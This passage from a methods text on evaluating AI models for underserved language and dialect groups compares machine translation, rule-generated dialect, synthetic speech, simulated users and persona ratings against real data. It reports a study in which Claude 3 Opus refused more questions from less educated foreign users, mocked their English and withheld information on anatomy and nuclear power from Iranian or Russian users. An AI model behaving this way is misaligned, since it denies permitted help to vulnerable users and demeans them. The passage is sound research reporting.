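An evaluator can test the smoothing method on another badly served group that has plenty of labels. If 500 members of that group have been tested, the evaluator can repeatedly draw 20 of them, apply the same smoothing and count how often the interval contains the failure rate for all 500. This shows how much the method hides a known problem, although the language group may be even more unusual. The surest check is to collect more labels from the language group itself. A new random sample of 196 members would typically give an interval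 of about 10% to 20%, which excludes the smoothed estimate of 7%.

Until then, the evaluator should publish the direct estimate of 15%, its interval of 5% to 36%, and the weight g beside the smoothed 7%. Someone who sees only the 7% could conclude that the model serves the language group almost as well as everyone else, without knowing that a prediction from other groups gets 88% of the weight in this figure.

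## Translated, rule-generated and synthesised test material

An evaluator who can find only 20 speakers of a language can still have a language model write thousands of messages in it. Such material is a synthetic proxy, meaning generated text, speech or behaviour that stands in for what the group would produce. Evaluators also translate existing tests by machine, apply a dialect's grammar rules to standard sentences, or have a program read text aloud. These methods take far less work than hiring dialect speakers to rewrite a test, but they add a bias that evaluators cannot detect from the generated material alone or remove by generating more of it.

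### Two translations of the same questions

*Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 open-weight models in 14 languages. The models choose between fixed options, for example to judge whether a message is harmful. Every model did worse outside English. The drop in accuracy was 4.1 percentage points on questions people had translated or written, but only 0.6 points on questions a language model had translated for the study.

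Those questions came from different tests and languages, so Du and colleagues also ran a paired control. They took 100 questions per language from Belebele, a reading comprehension test, and from XNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. All 25 models answered the same questions in English, in the test's human translation and in a language model's translation. The table gives the models' average accuracy.

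| Test | English | Human translation | Language model's translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele (13 languages) | 98.8% | 94.1% | 97.7% |
| XNLI (10 languages) | 91.2% | 81.2% | 87.1% |

Accuracy was higher on the language model's version in all 23 combinations of test and language, and the difference was statistically significant in 12. An evaluator with only those versions would have found a gap between English and the other languages of 1.1 points instead of 4.7 on Belebele, and 4.1 points instead of 10.0 on XNLI.

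The translations understated the models' failures more in some languages than in others. On Belebele, the gap hardly changed for German, but it shrank from 8.6 points to 1.2 for Hindi and from 15.3 to 6.2 for Tamil. The language model's translations would still have shown that Tamil speakers were the worst served, but they would have hidden most of the problem in Hindi.

Du and colleagues think the language model's translations are easier because they stay close to the English wording. Mistakes in the human translations could also explain part of the difference. Belebele's makers said their translators used no machine translation. However, in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026) found an Icelandic question in which the answer "Turkey", meaning the country, had become *kalkúnn*, the bird. They suspect the translators did use machine translation.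 Native speakers could distinguish between the two explanations by checking the questions that models answered correctly in only one version.

The control also covered only two tests and one translating model. The 25 models all derive from three base models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 25 unrelated models would be.

### Questions that translation breaks

Machine translation can also make a test too hard by garbling the questions. Ingimundarson and colleagues had three experts in Icelandic linguistics grade random samples from 12 Icelandic test sets as valid, flawed or severely flawed. In a machine translation of HellaSwag, which asks how a described situation is likely to continue, no expert considered any of the 250 sampled questions valid. The 109 questions sampled from WinoGrande, a common-sense test that people had translated and adapted for Iceland, included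 no severely flawed ones.

The same model can produce translations of very different quality. Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced two Icelandic versions of a set of American school science questions, and the experts rated about 20% of the sampled questions valid in the first and 55% in the second. One question in the first version consisted of the Icelandic word for "gases" repeated 399 times. The second version replaced foreign names with Icelandic ones, so it credited one of Louis Pasteur's discoveries to "Louis Guðmundsson".

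The experts sometimes knew that a machine had translated the questions, which may have made their judgements harsher. They also disagreed about how serious many of the flaws were, especially in HellaSwag. Ingimundarson and colleagues did not measure how the flaws affected models' scores, and a model can often answer a clumsy question correctly. Newer models probably translate Icelandic better than a model from 2024, but an evaluator still needs a native speaker to check a sample of the translations.

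Scoring can go wrong even when the questions are sound. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, found that their scoring program misread Greek numbers. Greek uses a full stop to separate thousands, so the program read the correct answer 114.200 as 114.2 instead of 114,200 and marked it wrong. This affected only five of 1,100 answers, but tests in English would not have exposed it.

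Broken questions raise the measured failure rate, and wording that stays close to English lowers it, so the two errors can cancel out. Suppose the model in the running case fails 15% of questions in the group's own wording but only 8% of sound machine translations, because these resemble English. It fails 80% of broken translations. If one translation in ten is broken, the measured rate is 0.9 × 8% + 0.1 × 80% = 15.2%, which is close to the true 15% only by accident. If the evaluator repaired the broken questions, the measured rate would fall to 8%.

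### Tests that suit the model that wrote them

Machine-translated questions can also favour one model over another. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained several models to reason in Greek and tested them on school mathematics problems, 250 translated by people and 1,095 by a commercial language model. Before any Greek training, the base model got 95.6% of the human translations right and 90.7% of the machine translations. Three versions with Greek training scored between 1.1 and 2.8 points higher on the machine translations than on the human ones.

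The two sets contained different problems, but every model was tested on both, so harder problems cannot explain why the base model's score fell while the others' rose. Kirouane and Petrocheilos point out that the translations and the mathematical part of the training data came from the same family of models. Unlike the base model, the trained versions had learned from Greek written in that family's style.

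This was enough to change the ranking. On the machine translations, two of the trained versions beat the base model by more than 4 points. On the human translations, the base model beat both, but only by four or five questions out of 250. Searching the training data for copied test questions would not have revealed the problem, because the training data shared the test's style but not its questions. Before choosing a model to translate a test, an evaluator should check which models produced the training data of the system under test.

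A model can gain a similar advantage by writing the whole test. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write 200 texts in Bemba, a language of Zambia, and in three other languages with little digital text. All three models translated the texts into English, and the model that wrote each text graded its translations. Each model ranked itself first on average across the four languages, and also in each individual language, except for Gemini on Kurdish.

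Part of the advantage came from the grading. When an independent program graded the translations, the models' own texts still improved their average rank by 0.09 to 0.24 places, compared with 0.26 to 0.55 when the models graded themselves. Xu and colleagues trace the remaining advantage to repetitive writing. For example, 22% of Gemini's texts got stuck repeating phrases. Models translated their own repetitive texts better than other models did, and keeping only the most varied quarter of the texts reduced the advantage.

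Xu and colleagues describe the bias as near zero in English and Korean, where the models write more varied text, although GPT-4.1 still ranked itself about 0.2 places higher than the other models ranked it. They had no human rankings for these tests, so they compared each model's ranking of itself with the rankings from the other two, which may also be biased. The results still suggest that generated tests are least neutral in the languages where human-written ones are hardest to find.

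### Dialect by rule and dialect by prompt

For dialects, an evaluator can apply grammar rules to standard sentences instead of translating them freely. The best-known program for English is Multi-VALUE, which Ziems and colleagues published in 2023. It takes its rules from eWAVE, a database in which linguists record the grammatical features of varieties of English and how widespread each one is. The program works in three steps:

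1. Analyse the grammar of a standard sentence.
2. Find the places where a feature recorded for the chosen dialect could apply.
3. Apply each feature with a probability that depends on how widespread it is.

Han (2026), in *Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery*, built a similar program for Korean dialects. It gives a weight of 1 to the word forms most specific to a region, 0.6 to the next group and 0.3 to the rest.

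A simple rule might turn "she is at work" into "she at work", which is grammatical in African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Other features depend on meaning. "She be working" means that she usually works, so a program should produce it only if the original sentence describes a habit, not a single occasion. *EnDive* (Gupta, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) gives this use of "be" as an example of what rules often miss.

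One advantage of rules over rewriting by hand is that an evaluator can add a single dialect feature and leave the rest of the sentence unchanged, so any extra failures must come from that feature. Dialect speakers usually change several things at once when they rewrite a prompt.

EnDive uses a language model instead of rules. Gupta and colleagues gave GPT-4o three example sentences from eWAVE for each of five dialects and asked it to rewrite questions from 12 standard tests in that dialect. The dialects were AAVE and the English of India, Jamaica, Singapore and Mexican American communities. Native speakers rated a random sample of the rewritten questions for faithfulness, fluency and formality, and every average score was above 6 out of 7.

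Gupta and colleagues also ran the same questions through Multi-VALUE. It converted all of them into AAVE, but for the other four dialects it converted no more than 42% of the questions in one reading test and about 12% of the programming tasks. The sentences a program can convert may be simpler than the rest, which would bias the test.

Three language models then compared the two sets of sentences in every dialect except Mexican American English, which had too few left. They chose EnDive's at least 70% of the time in every comparison, and often 100%. This is weak evidence that EnDive's sentences are closer to real dialect. GPT-4o, one of the judges, had written them. The other two judges also chose them, so self-preference is not the whole explanation, but language models may all favour smooth text. Native speakers would be better judges, but they rated only EnDive's sentences.

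The models tested in EnDive mostly did worse in dialect. When DeepSeek-V3 answered directly, it solved 61% of one set of mathematics problems in AAVE and 90% of the standard versions. Step-by-step reasoning narrowed the gap to 84% against 90%. To estimate how often a model fails dialect speakers, an evaluator would also need to know how often those speakers write sentences like the ones in the test, and EnDive deliberately leaves out sentences with the mildest dialect.

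Gupta and colleagues removed any rewrite that shared too much wording with the original, to make the test challenging. For Indian English, this removed over 70% of the questions in three of the 12 tests. The remaining questions can overstate a group's failure rate, just as a test entirely in dialect does when many members often switch to the standard language.

### When the generator and the scorer share a word list

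Han's Korean study shows how a check on generated dialect can become circular. The study tests synthetic training data, which developers use because the licence for the real Korean dialect recordings forbids sharing them. Han trained one copy of a language model on real dialect sentences and others on sentences made by rule, then calculated what share of the improvement from real data the synthetic data also produced.

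The dialectness score counted known dialect word forms in the sentences that a model wrote. On this score, the best synthetic training recovered 92% of the improvement from real data. On a related score for using the right region's forms, it recovered 119%, a larger improvement than real data gave. Han then found that the rules behind the synthetic data could generate every word form on the scoring list, so the model had been trained on the same words that the scores counted.

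To measure the effect, Han withheld 20% of the word forms from the rules, made new training data and scored the resulting model only on the withheld forms. Its dialectness recovery was 8.1%, compared with 91.8% for a model trained on the same number of examples whose rules had included those forms. On three measures that did not use the list, the new model did at least as well as the other model. These were understanding dialect sentences, naming their region and writing sentences similar to those of real speakers.

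Han also kept the same models and changed only the scoring list. The median recovery was −55% when the list and the rules had no overlap, so the synthetic training appeared to do harm, and 85% when they overlapped completely. The main comparison used one training run per condition and no human judged the output, but a second sample of training data gave almost the same result, 8.4%.

None of this measures how well a rule-generated test estimates a failure rate, but the danger of using the same list to generate and check sentences still applies. If an evaluator generates sentences from a list of dialect features and then checks their authenticity by counting those features, the sentences will pass even if they sound odd to a speaker of the dialect.

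The same problem arises if a developer trains on text generated by the same rules as the test. In the running case, suppose the features covered by the rules cause 5 of the group's 10 extra percentage points of failure, and training removes those 5. The group's true failure rate falls from 15% to 10%, but a test made with the same rules will show 5%, the same as for everyone else. No test question has leaked, so a search for copied text will find nothing. The evaluator can guard against this by keeping some features out of any published rules and testing those separately, or by using sentences from real speakers.

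### How many recordings a synthetic voice is worth

Text-to-speech programs can read any sentence aloud, which makes them tempting for testing speech recognisers. In *Synthetic Twins*, Tuncer, Türkel and colleagues (2026) calculated how many real recordings a synthetic test set is worth. A set is worth 50 recordings if its estimate of a recogniser's word error rate is off by as much as an estimate from 50 randomly chosen real recordings would be on average.

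The same idea works for a failure rate. A random sample of n results has an average error of about √(2/π) times its standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true failure rate. Setting this equal to the proxy's bias b gives

worth ≈ (2/π) × p(1 − p) / b²

If the true failure rate is 15%, a large generated test whose estimate is 7 percentage points off is about as accurate as a test with 17 real results. If the estimate is only 2 points off, the generated test is about as accurate as one with 200 real results. Once the generated test is large, its exact size no longer matters.

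Tuncer and colleagues made synthetic copies of 507 recordings in which Turkish volunteers read sentences aloud. They started with a ready-made voice, then tried to match the real recordings more closely. One step cloned each speaker's voice from a different recording. Another reproduced the recording conditions, including background noise, loudness and the effects of the microphone and file compression. The table shows how many real recordings each version was worth with three text-to-speech programs, averaged over six recognisers.

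| Version | XTTS | Chatterbox | VoxCPM2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made voice | 9 | 56 | 2 |
| Ready-made voice, real recording conditions | 45 | 26 | 2 |
| Cloned voice | 32 | 21 | 3 |
| Cloned voice, real recording conditions | 19 | 122 | 7 |

Adding real recording conditions to the synthetic speech made it harder to recognise. This helped when the synthetic voice was too easy. The word error rate for XTTS's ready-made voice was 5.7 points lower than for real speech, and adding the conditions reduced the gap to 1.8 points. Chatterbox's ready-made voice was already about as hard to recognise as real speech, so adding the conditions made it too hard.

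Cloning the speaker's voice mainly helped to show which sentences were difficult. With Chatterbox, it raised the correlation between errors on the real and synthetic versions of a sentence from 0.41 to 0.55. Adding generic noise to the output of a fourth program, Piper, lowered this correlation from 0.48 to about 0.40, although it raised the worth of the output from 4 recordings to between 31 and 39.

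Matching the speaking rate as well made the XTTS copies much too hard, with an error rate 13.5 points higher than for the real speech. Tuncer and colleagues suspect that XTTS distorts speech when it changes the speed.

The best result, 122 recordings, is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 49 to 239, and it fell to 70 when Tuncer and colleagues used 19 recognisers. In a second collection of Turkish recordings, Chatterbox's ready-made voice was worth 8 recordings and its cloned voice about 50. The gain from cloning is therefore fairly consistent there, but an evaluator cannot tell which program and settings will work best without comparing their output with real speech.

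### Copies of impaired speech

Synthetic recordings are most needed for people with dysarthria, whose speech is unclear because they have difficulty controlling the muscles used to speak. Long recording sessions can tire them, and cloning a voice requires only a short sample. The Turkish speakers were volunteers reading aloud, so their results give only indirect evidence about dysarthric speech.

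The closer a clone came to the speaker's voice, the better it reproduced which sentences were hard to recognise. VoxCPM2 made the closest clones by an automatic measure of voice similarity, and their sentence-by-sentence correlation with real speech was 0.62, the highest in the study. A good clone of someone with dysarthria might preserve some of what makes their speech hard to recognise.

But those same clones were far too easy for recognisers, whose word error rate was 10.2 points lower than on the real recordings. If a program copied the sound of a dysarthric speaker's voice but pronounced the words more clearly, the test would miss the failures it was meant to find. Slowing the speech down could cause the opposite error, judging by the XTTS copies with matched speaking rates.

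Synthetic speech can understate how often models fail on children's speech. Tuncer and colleagues report that the WildASR test avoids synthetic speech because models made almost six times as many errors on real children's speech as on synthetic versions.

An evaluator would also need to check the clones separately for mild and severe impairment, because error rates in the recordings discussed earlier differed so much with severity. A program that copies mild dysarthria well could still make severe dysarthria sound much too clear, and an average over all speakers might not show this problem.

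### Ranking models, finding faults and estimating a rate

A biased proxy can still rank models correctly if it is about equally wrong for all of them. With Chatterbox, every version of the synthetic test put the six recognisers in the same order as the real recordings did, even the version worth only 21 recordings. In the second Turkish collection, the ready-made voice reversed two of the 15 pairs of recognisers, and the cloned voice with real recording conditions reversed one.

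Rankings become unreliable when the bias differs between models, as it did in the Greek tests, or when the models are close in quality. Xu and colleagues found that tests written by Gemini, GPT-4.1 and Claude all ranked three weaker open-weight models in the same order, because the differences were large. To compare strong models, an evaluator should at least use a test generator unrelated to any of them.

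Flaws in generated test material matter less when it is used to find faults. If a model fails a generated message, a native speaker can check whether a member of the group might write it and whether the answer is wrong. Many failures will be false alarms. In the Turkish study, about a quarter of all results with XTTS voices showed an error on the synthetic version but none on the real recording. Finding no failures is less informative, since a language model's translations hid most of the gap for Hindi.

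Estimating a failure rate is the hardest task for proxy material, because the size of the bias matters as well as its direction. If a proxy puts the language group's failure rate at 8%, the evaluator cannot tell from that figure alone whether the true rate is 5% or 15%, and needs some results from the group itself.

### Correcting a proxy with a small real sample

The correction works like the one for an automatic grader, but uses results on generated material instead of the grader's scores.

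Suppose the evaluator translates 10,000 questions by machine, and the model fails 8% of them. Members of the language group then rewrite a random 200 of the questions in their own words. The model fails 32 of the rewrites (16%) and 17 of the machine translations of the same 200 questions (8.5%). The failure rate is 7.5 points higher on the rewrites, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 questions is 8% + 7.5% = 15.5%.

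If the model fails both versions of 14 questions, the margin of error is about 4.4 points, compared with 5.1 points for the 200 rewrites alone. Reaching 4.4 points without the translations would take about 267 rewrites. The 10,000 translations therefore save members from writing about 67 prompts, which is useful but a small saving for that many translations. The result applies only to these questions, which may differ from what members usually ask.

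After this correction, a proxy's average bias matters less than how well it predicts individual results. VoxCPM2's clones were worth only three recordings on their own because they were so easy to recognise, but a real sample can correct that bias and make use of their 0.62 correlation with real speech. By the usual formula for the tuned correction, 100 real recordings combined with these clones would be worth roughly 100 / (1 − 0.62²), or 162, real recordings alone. Combined with XTTS's ready-made voice, whose correlation was 0.38, they would be worth about 117.

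These gains depend on the synthetic voices representing the whole group. Generating more sentences in the same few voices cannot make up for recording too few people, just as collecting a thousand prompts from five speakers cannot.

Tuncer and colleagues recommend using a small set of real recordings both to choose the text-to-speech program and settings and to report how useful the synthetic set is. If the same recordings serve both purposes, the chosen version will tend to look better than it is, because it was chosen partly by chance. An evaluator can avoid this by using half of the recordings to choose the version and the other half to measure its bias. Tuncer and colleagues have not yet worked out how small the real set can be.

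The evaluator must also work out the correction separately for each model. In the Greek tests, the base model scored 4.9 points lower on machine translations than on human ones. One of the trained versions scored 95.3% on machine translations, so adding the same 4.9 points would have given it an impossible 100.2%. It actually scored 93.6% on the human translations.

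## Simulated users and invented user profiles

Evaluators can use a language model to stand in for members of a group, as well as to generate the kind of text they write. They can describe an invented person to the model under test and see whether its answers change. They can also have a second model play the user (a simulated user) in a whole conversation with the system, or ask a model to rate answers as a member of the group would. None of these methods requires finding real members, which makes them tempting for the groups that are hardest to find.

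### The same question from a different person

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara tested models with invented user descriptions in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2026). They put a short first-person biography before each of 817 TruthfulQA questions about common misconceptions and 1,000 SciQ science exam questions. The biographies varied the user's education, command of English and country of origin. GPT-4 wrote many of them after being told, for example, to describe someone "very uneducated" who "speaks poor English". Others came from the web pages of real doctoral students, with the names and countries changed.

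The researchers tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B, all from 2024. On TruthfulQA, all three gave fewer correct answers to less educated users and to non-native speakers of English than to users with no biography. On SciQ, GPT-4's drops in this first experiment were not statistically significant.

A second experiment used pairs of biographies with the same hobbies and almost the same wording, so that only education differed. The table gives the share of science questions that each model answered correctly.

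| Model | No biography | American, high education | American, low education | Iranian, high education | Iranian, low education |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.2% | 95.4% | 96.2% | 96.0% | 95.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 95.6% | 94.1% | 91.7% | 94.8% | 69.3% |
| Llama 3-8B | 88.7% | 67.4% | 74.3% | 77.0% | 66.0% |

A refusal counts as a failure to answer correctly. Across all the experiments, Claude refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. GPT-4 refused almost none, and Llama refused about 2% either way. The researchers found condescending or mocking language, including imitations of broken English, in 44% of Claude's refusals to less educated users. Claude also withheld information on subjects such as anatomy and nuclear power from less educated users from Iran or Russia. *Study*, a news article about the experiment from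 the MIT Center for Constructive Communication, adds that Claude answered the same questions correctly for other users.

### What a biography can show about real speakers

When only the user's biography changes and the question stays the same, any consistent change in the answers must come from the biography. Such changes matter for chat services that store facts about their users and add them to later conversations. A model that gives worse science answers after reading that someone left school early has a fault, regardless of how that person writes.

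A biography can lower a model's accuracy just by adding distracting text. Llama did much worse on science questions with any of the four biographies, and worse for the highly educated American than for the less educated one. Someone who compared only the less educated American's biography with no biography at all would have blamed low education for a drop of 14 points. A fair comparison uses two biographies that differ in only one trait.

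Each biography also describes only one person. Claude answered 69% of science questions correctly when given the biography of one less educated Iranian, but about 80% when given another's, with either a man's or a woman's name. Asking a thousand questions with one biography shows precisely how a model treats that invented character, but an evaluator would need many different biographies to learn how it treats less educated Iranians in general.

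Even with many biographies, the test would not measure the failure rate for real speakers, because the questions were in fluent standard English. A member of the group would ask about different things in different words, and would seldom begin with a life story. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also acknowledge that language models tend to exaggerate and caricature the people they describe.

In the running case, suppose the model fails 5% of questions in the main language, and 7% of the same questions with a note that the user belongs to the language group. The note therefore adds 2 percentage points to the failure rate. The group's true failure rate is 15%, but a test in the main language cannot detect failures caused by members' own wording. A model could perform equally well for every invented profile and still be unable to read the group's language.

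### Customers played by a model and by people

A simulated user writes its own messages. τ-Bench, a widely used test of AI agents for customer service, has a language model play the customer. In one task, the customer wants to exchange a keyboard and a thermostat. If the right keyboard is out of stock, the customer wants to exchange only the thermostat. The agent succeeds if it leaves the shop's database in exactly the correct state and tells the customer everything they needed to know.

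In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested whether these simulated customers predict how an agent performs with real people. They first ran each retail task five times, with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They then chose 18 tasks, three from each of six difficulty levels, based on how many of the five runs succeeded (zero to five). This selection fixed the simulated success rate at 50%.

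People then played the customers in the same tasks, with GPT-4o still as the agent. Each participant did four tasks. The American participants were White speakers of standard American English and Black speakers of AAVE, in three age bands. Participants from India, Kenya and Nigeria were all aged 18 to 34. Each group had about 40 people, except the oldest AAVE group, which had 22. Most participants came from Prolific, but the Nigerians came through snowball sampling.

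| Group | Success rate | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| – aged 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| – aged 35–54 | 52.2% | 11.3 |
| – aged 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| AAVE, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| – aged 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| – aged 35–54 | 39.9% | 21.6 |
| – aged 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
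| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The simulated customers' success rate was within one percentage point of the rate for speakers of standard American English, but almost 11 points above the rate for AAVE speakers. The gap between the two dialect groups remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It grew from 8 points in the youngest age group to 19 in the oldest. The differences between countries were not statistically significant.

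As with automatic graders, a correction estimated from one group would be wrong for another. A correction based on speakers of standard American English would raise the simulated success rate by 0.6 points, while one based on AAVE speakers would lower it by 10.6 points.

### How the calibration error works

The calibration error compares simulated and real customers at each level of difficulty:

calibration error = Σ wᵢ |hᵢ − sᵢ|

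Here sᵢ is the success rate with simulated customers at level i, hᵢ is the rate with people, and wᵢ is the share of human conversations at that level. The vertical bars make every difference positive, so errors in opposite directions cannot cancel out.

American participants succeeded in 30.8% of conversations on the hardest tasks, where the simulated customers had never succeeded. On tasks where the simulated rate was 60%, people succeeded only 39.0% of the time. Errors in opposite directions like these offset each other in an average, which explains how speakers of standard American English could have a calibration error of 11.7 points even though their average success rate almost matched the simulated one.

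Chance also produces some calibration error, because the measure is never negative. Even if simulated customers matched a group perfectly, a sample of 40 people doing four tasks each would give an average error of about 4.6 points. With all ages of a dialect group combined, chance would produce less than 3 points, so errors of 11.7 and 20.3 are clearly real. The difference between India and Kenya could easily be due to chance.

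The difficulty levels are noisy too. If simulated customers complete a task 20% of the time, they have a 33% chance of failing it in all five runs, which would place it among the hardest tasks. Some of the error at that level may therefore come from sorting the tasks on so few runs.

### Polite customers who follow instructions

The result also depends on which model plays the customer. With the same agent on all 115 retail tasks, the success rate was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did, possibly because the newer model had seen the tasks in training. This 9-point difference is almost as large as the 10-point gap an evaluator would be looking for in the running case.

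Simulated customers used polite expressions such as "please" and "thank you" in 39% of their messages, compared with 20% for people. They also asked questions roughly twice as often as people did. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people to see who had caused the failure. With simulated customers, they blamed the agent alone in 49% and the customer alone in 40%. With people, they blamed the agent in 24% and the customer in 62%. Someone who studied only the simulated failures would see the agent make mistakes with clear requests, but could overlook how badly it handles incomplete ones.

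The success rates are harder to interpret because participants were following written instructions rather than pursuing something they wanted. If a participant misread the instructions, τ-Bench would count a failure even if the agent did what the person asked. The agent took the right action with the wrong details in 39% of tasks for AAVE speakers and 25% for speakers of standard American English. This difference could be because the agent misunderstood the dialect, participants misread the task, or both.

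Seshadri and colleagues tried two changes to the simulated customer's instructions. Telling it to be less polite reduced the calibration error by 4.9 points for AAVE speakers but increased it by 2.4 points for speakers of standard American English. Giving it a typical name and a home city reduced the error by 7.9 points for India but increased it by 8.6 points for Kenya. Evaluators who add a description of a member of the language group to a simulated user's instructions therefore need results from real members to know whether the description helped.

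The study also tested only one agent model, from May 2024, on English-language shopping tasks. The 22 people in the oldest AAVE group had only about 88 conversations, so the margin of error is about 10 points even if those conversations were independent. The two American groups differ in race as well as dialect. The study excluded people who said they used a mixture of standard English and AAVE, so the 11-point gap may not apply to the many speakers who switch between them.

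### Models as survey respondents

Some failures, such as rudeness or condescension, depend on how members of the group see the answer. An evaluator might therefore ask a model to rate answers in the role, or persona, of a group member. Most of the evidence on whether this works comes from opinion surveys, because researchers can compare the model's replies with those of real people.

In *Synthetic social data* (2025), Ivetta, Moradbakhti and Calvo compared six models' answers with people's answers to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. They used 15 questions about the economy and living standards, and compared answers for the UK, the US, Argentina and China. Each prompt gave an invented person's age, sex, country, education and social class, and the prompts for Argentina and China were in Spanish and Mandarin. The models' average answers differed significantly from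 the human average in 94% of comparisons.

Ivetta and colleagues then drew small random samples of real respondents and checked whether the sample's average or the model's synthetic average was closer to the population's. The sample's average was closer in 47.5% of cases with one respondent, 60.8% with two, and over 86% with 16.

In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) tested how well four models could predict particular people's survey answers from facts such as their age, education and country. They compared the models with a lookup table that gives the most common answer among other real people with the same traits. On a US survey of social attitudes, the table was right 58.9% of the time, and the best model only matched it. On the World Values Survey, the table was right about 39% of the time, and the models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate.

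The models also exaggerated the differences between groups. Americans' political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in their confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the models' simulated answers. On one international question about the government's responsibility to provide for people, answers from people with different education levels differed by less than 5 points in reality and by 74 points in the simulation. Larger models did not exaggerate less. An evaluator who compared groups using simulated ratings could wrongly conclude that one group is badly served. This is the opposite of the error in *Lost in Simulation*, where simulated customers hid a gap.

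Models did much better at reproducing the overall spread of answers, especially when Chen and colleagues asked them for the probability of each answer instead of a single choice. But a good overall match is weak evidence that a model is accurate for a group that makes up 1% of the population.

Models also show no obvious advantage over a statistical method when simulating speakers of a small language. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) gave 37 models the profiles of real Lithuanian employees and had them answer a 68-item questionnaire about work. The researchers scored how closely the answers matched the patterns in the human data. The best model scored 0.81, while a purely statistical method that reproduced the patterns in other employees' answers scored 0.82. The real answers of the same people scored 0.89. The models got the direction of most relationships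 right, but their answers varied too little and showed some relationships that were absent from the human data.

Both the lookup table and the statistical method need real answers from similar people. If surveys have missed a group, an evaluator doesn't have those answers and can't check the model's answers either.

### How many people a model is worth

Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, turn the error of simulated answers into a number of people. If a model's simulated population says yes 60% of the time and the real one 40%, a few simulated answers give a wide interval that probably includes 40%. Hundreds of answers give a narrow interval around 60%. The method finds how many simulated answers an evaluator can use before the intervals become too narrow:

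1. Collect many questions that real people have already answered, similar to the new question.
2. Have the model simulate answers to each one, and calculate a confidence interval from the first k answers. The intervals are wider than usual to allow for the model's bias.
3. Increase k until the intervals miss the human average on too many questions.
4. Divide the largest acceptable k by the factor that allowed for the bias. The result is the number of people the model is worth.

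For yes-or-no questions and 95% intervals, the answer is roughly

worth ≈ 1.96² × q(1 − q) / g²

where q is the simulated share of yes answers and g is a gap between the simulated and real shares that only one question in 20 exceeds. Tuncer and colleagues' measure for synthetic speech, by comparison, uses the error in a single estimate.

On questions about Americans' opinions, GPT-4o's simulated answers were as informative as answers from about 58 real people, the highest number for any of the eight models tested. On school mathematics, where the models had to imitate pupils' right and wrong answers, the number was about 20 or lower for every model.

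Fifty-eight people is a small sample for measuring a failure rate. If a model's simulated answers were as informative as answers from 58 people and put the language group's failure rate at 8%, the confidence interval would run from about 1% to 15%, so the group could fail less often than other users or three times as often. Estimating a failure rate of 15% to within 5 points takes 196 people, and generating more simulated answers would not make the estimate that precise.

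GPT-4o's figure of 58 people applies to the American public on opinion questions, and the figure for the language group could be close to zero. To find out, an evaluator would need a set of questions that real members of the group had answered. Huang and colleagues had at least 400 answers to each opinion question and 100 to each mathematics question. Their guarantee also weakens when there are few questions, falling from 95% to about 75% with 50 questions. An evaluator who could collect that much data from the language group would have little need for a simulation.

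### When a model beats a few people

There is a good argument for using models anyway when the alternative is asking a handful of people. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, asked models to estimate what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find an online comment toxic. They compared the estimates with the judgements of at least 50 members of each group. A single estimate from a model was closer to the truth than one person's judgement. For women's opinions, it was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's judgements.

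To explain this, Amin and colleagues divide the expected squared error of an average of k estimates into three parts:

expected squared error = B² + c × V + (1 − c) × V/k

B is the bias, V is the variance of a single estimate, and c is the correlation between the errors of different estimates. Only the last part shrinks as k grows. Asking the same model again removes very little error, because its estimates hardly vary and share the same bias.

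Suppose 30% of the language group would find an answer offensive. If we estimate that share by asking one member, a yes counts as 100% and a no as 0%, so the estimate is typically off by 46 percentage points. Members' answers are right on average, so asking more of them reduces the error. The average of five members is typically off by about 20 points, and the average of 100 by less than 5. A model that always estimates 50% is also off by 20 points, about the same as five members, but asking it again doesn't reduce the error.

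People were also bad at guessing what others would think. They were less accurate than the models when estimating the opinions of their own gender, and even less accurate for another gender, especially when women estimated men's opinions. If an evaluator can't recruit members of a group, asking outsiders to imagine its views may therefore be worse than asking a model.

These results conflict less with those from the World Values Survey than they seem to. Ivetta and colleagues had models play individuals and averaged their answers, whereas Amin and colleagues asked models directly for the group's percentage. Chen and colleagues also found that asking for probabilities worked better than asking for single answers.

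The argument for simulating users is weakest for rare groups. On a second dataset, which contains safety ratings of chatbot conversations, the model's error was larger for more specific groups and generally larger for less common racial groups. People also did better than most models at identifying which comments men and non-binary people would judge differently. Letting models reason before answering sometimes made their estimates worse, especially for non-binary people, because the models applied a general definition of toxicity instead of estimating what the group would say.

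Amin and colleagues conclude that human judgement remains necessary for rare or very specific groups. Their method also estimates opinions, so it can miss failures that are not a matter of opinion, such as factual errors. For example, a chatbot might tell a speaker of a small language the wrong deadline for a benefit, and every member of the group might still rate the answer as helpful.

### Persona ratings and a skewed human sample

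An evaluator can combine persona ratings with human ratings. Prediction-powered inference, described earlier for automatic graders, uses human labels to correct a model's ratings, but it requires the labelled cases to be a random subset. Members recruited through a panel are not a random subset of the group, and some skip rating answers they find upsetting.

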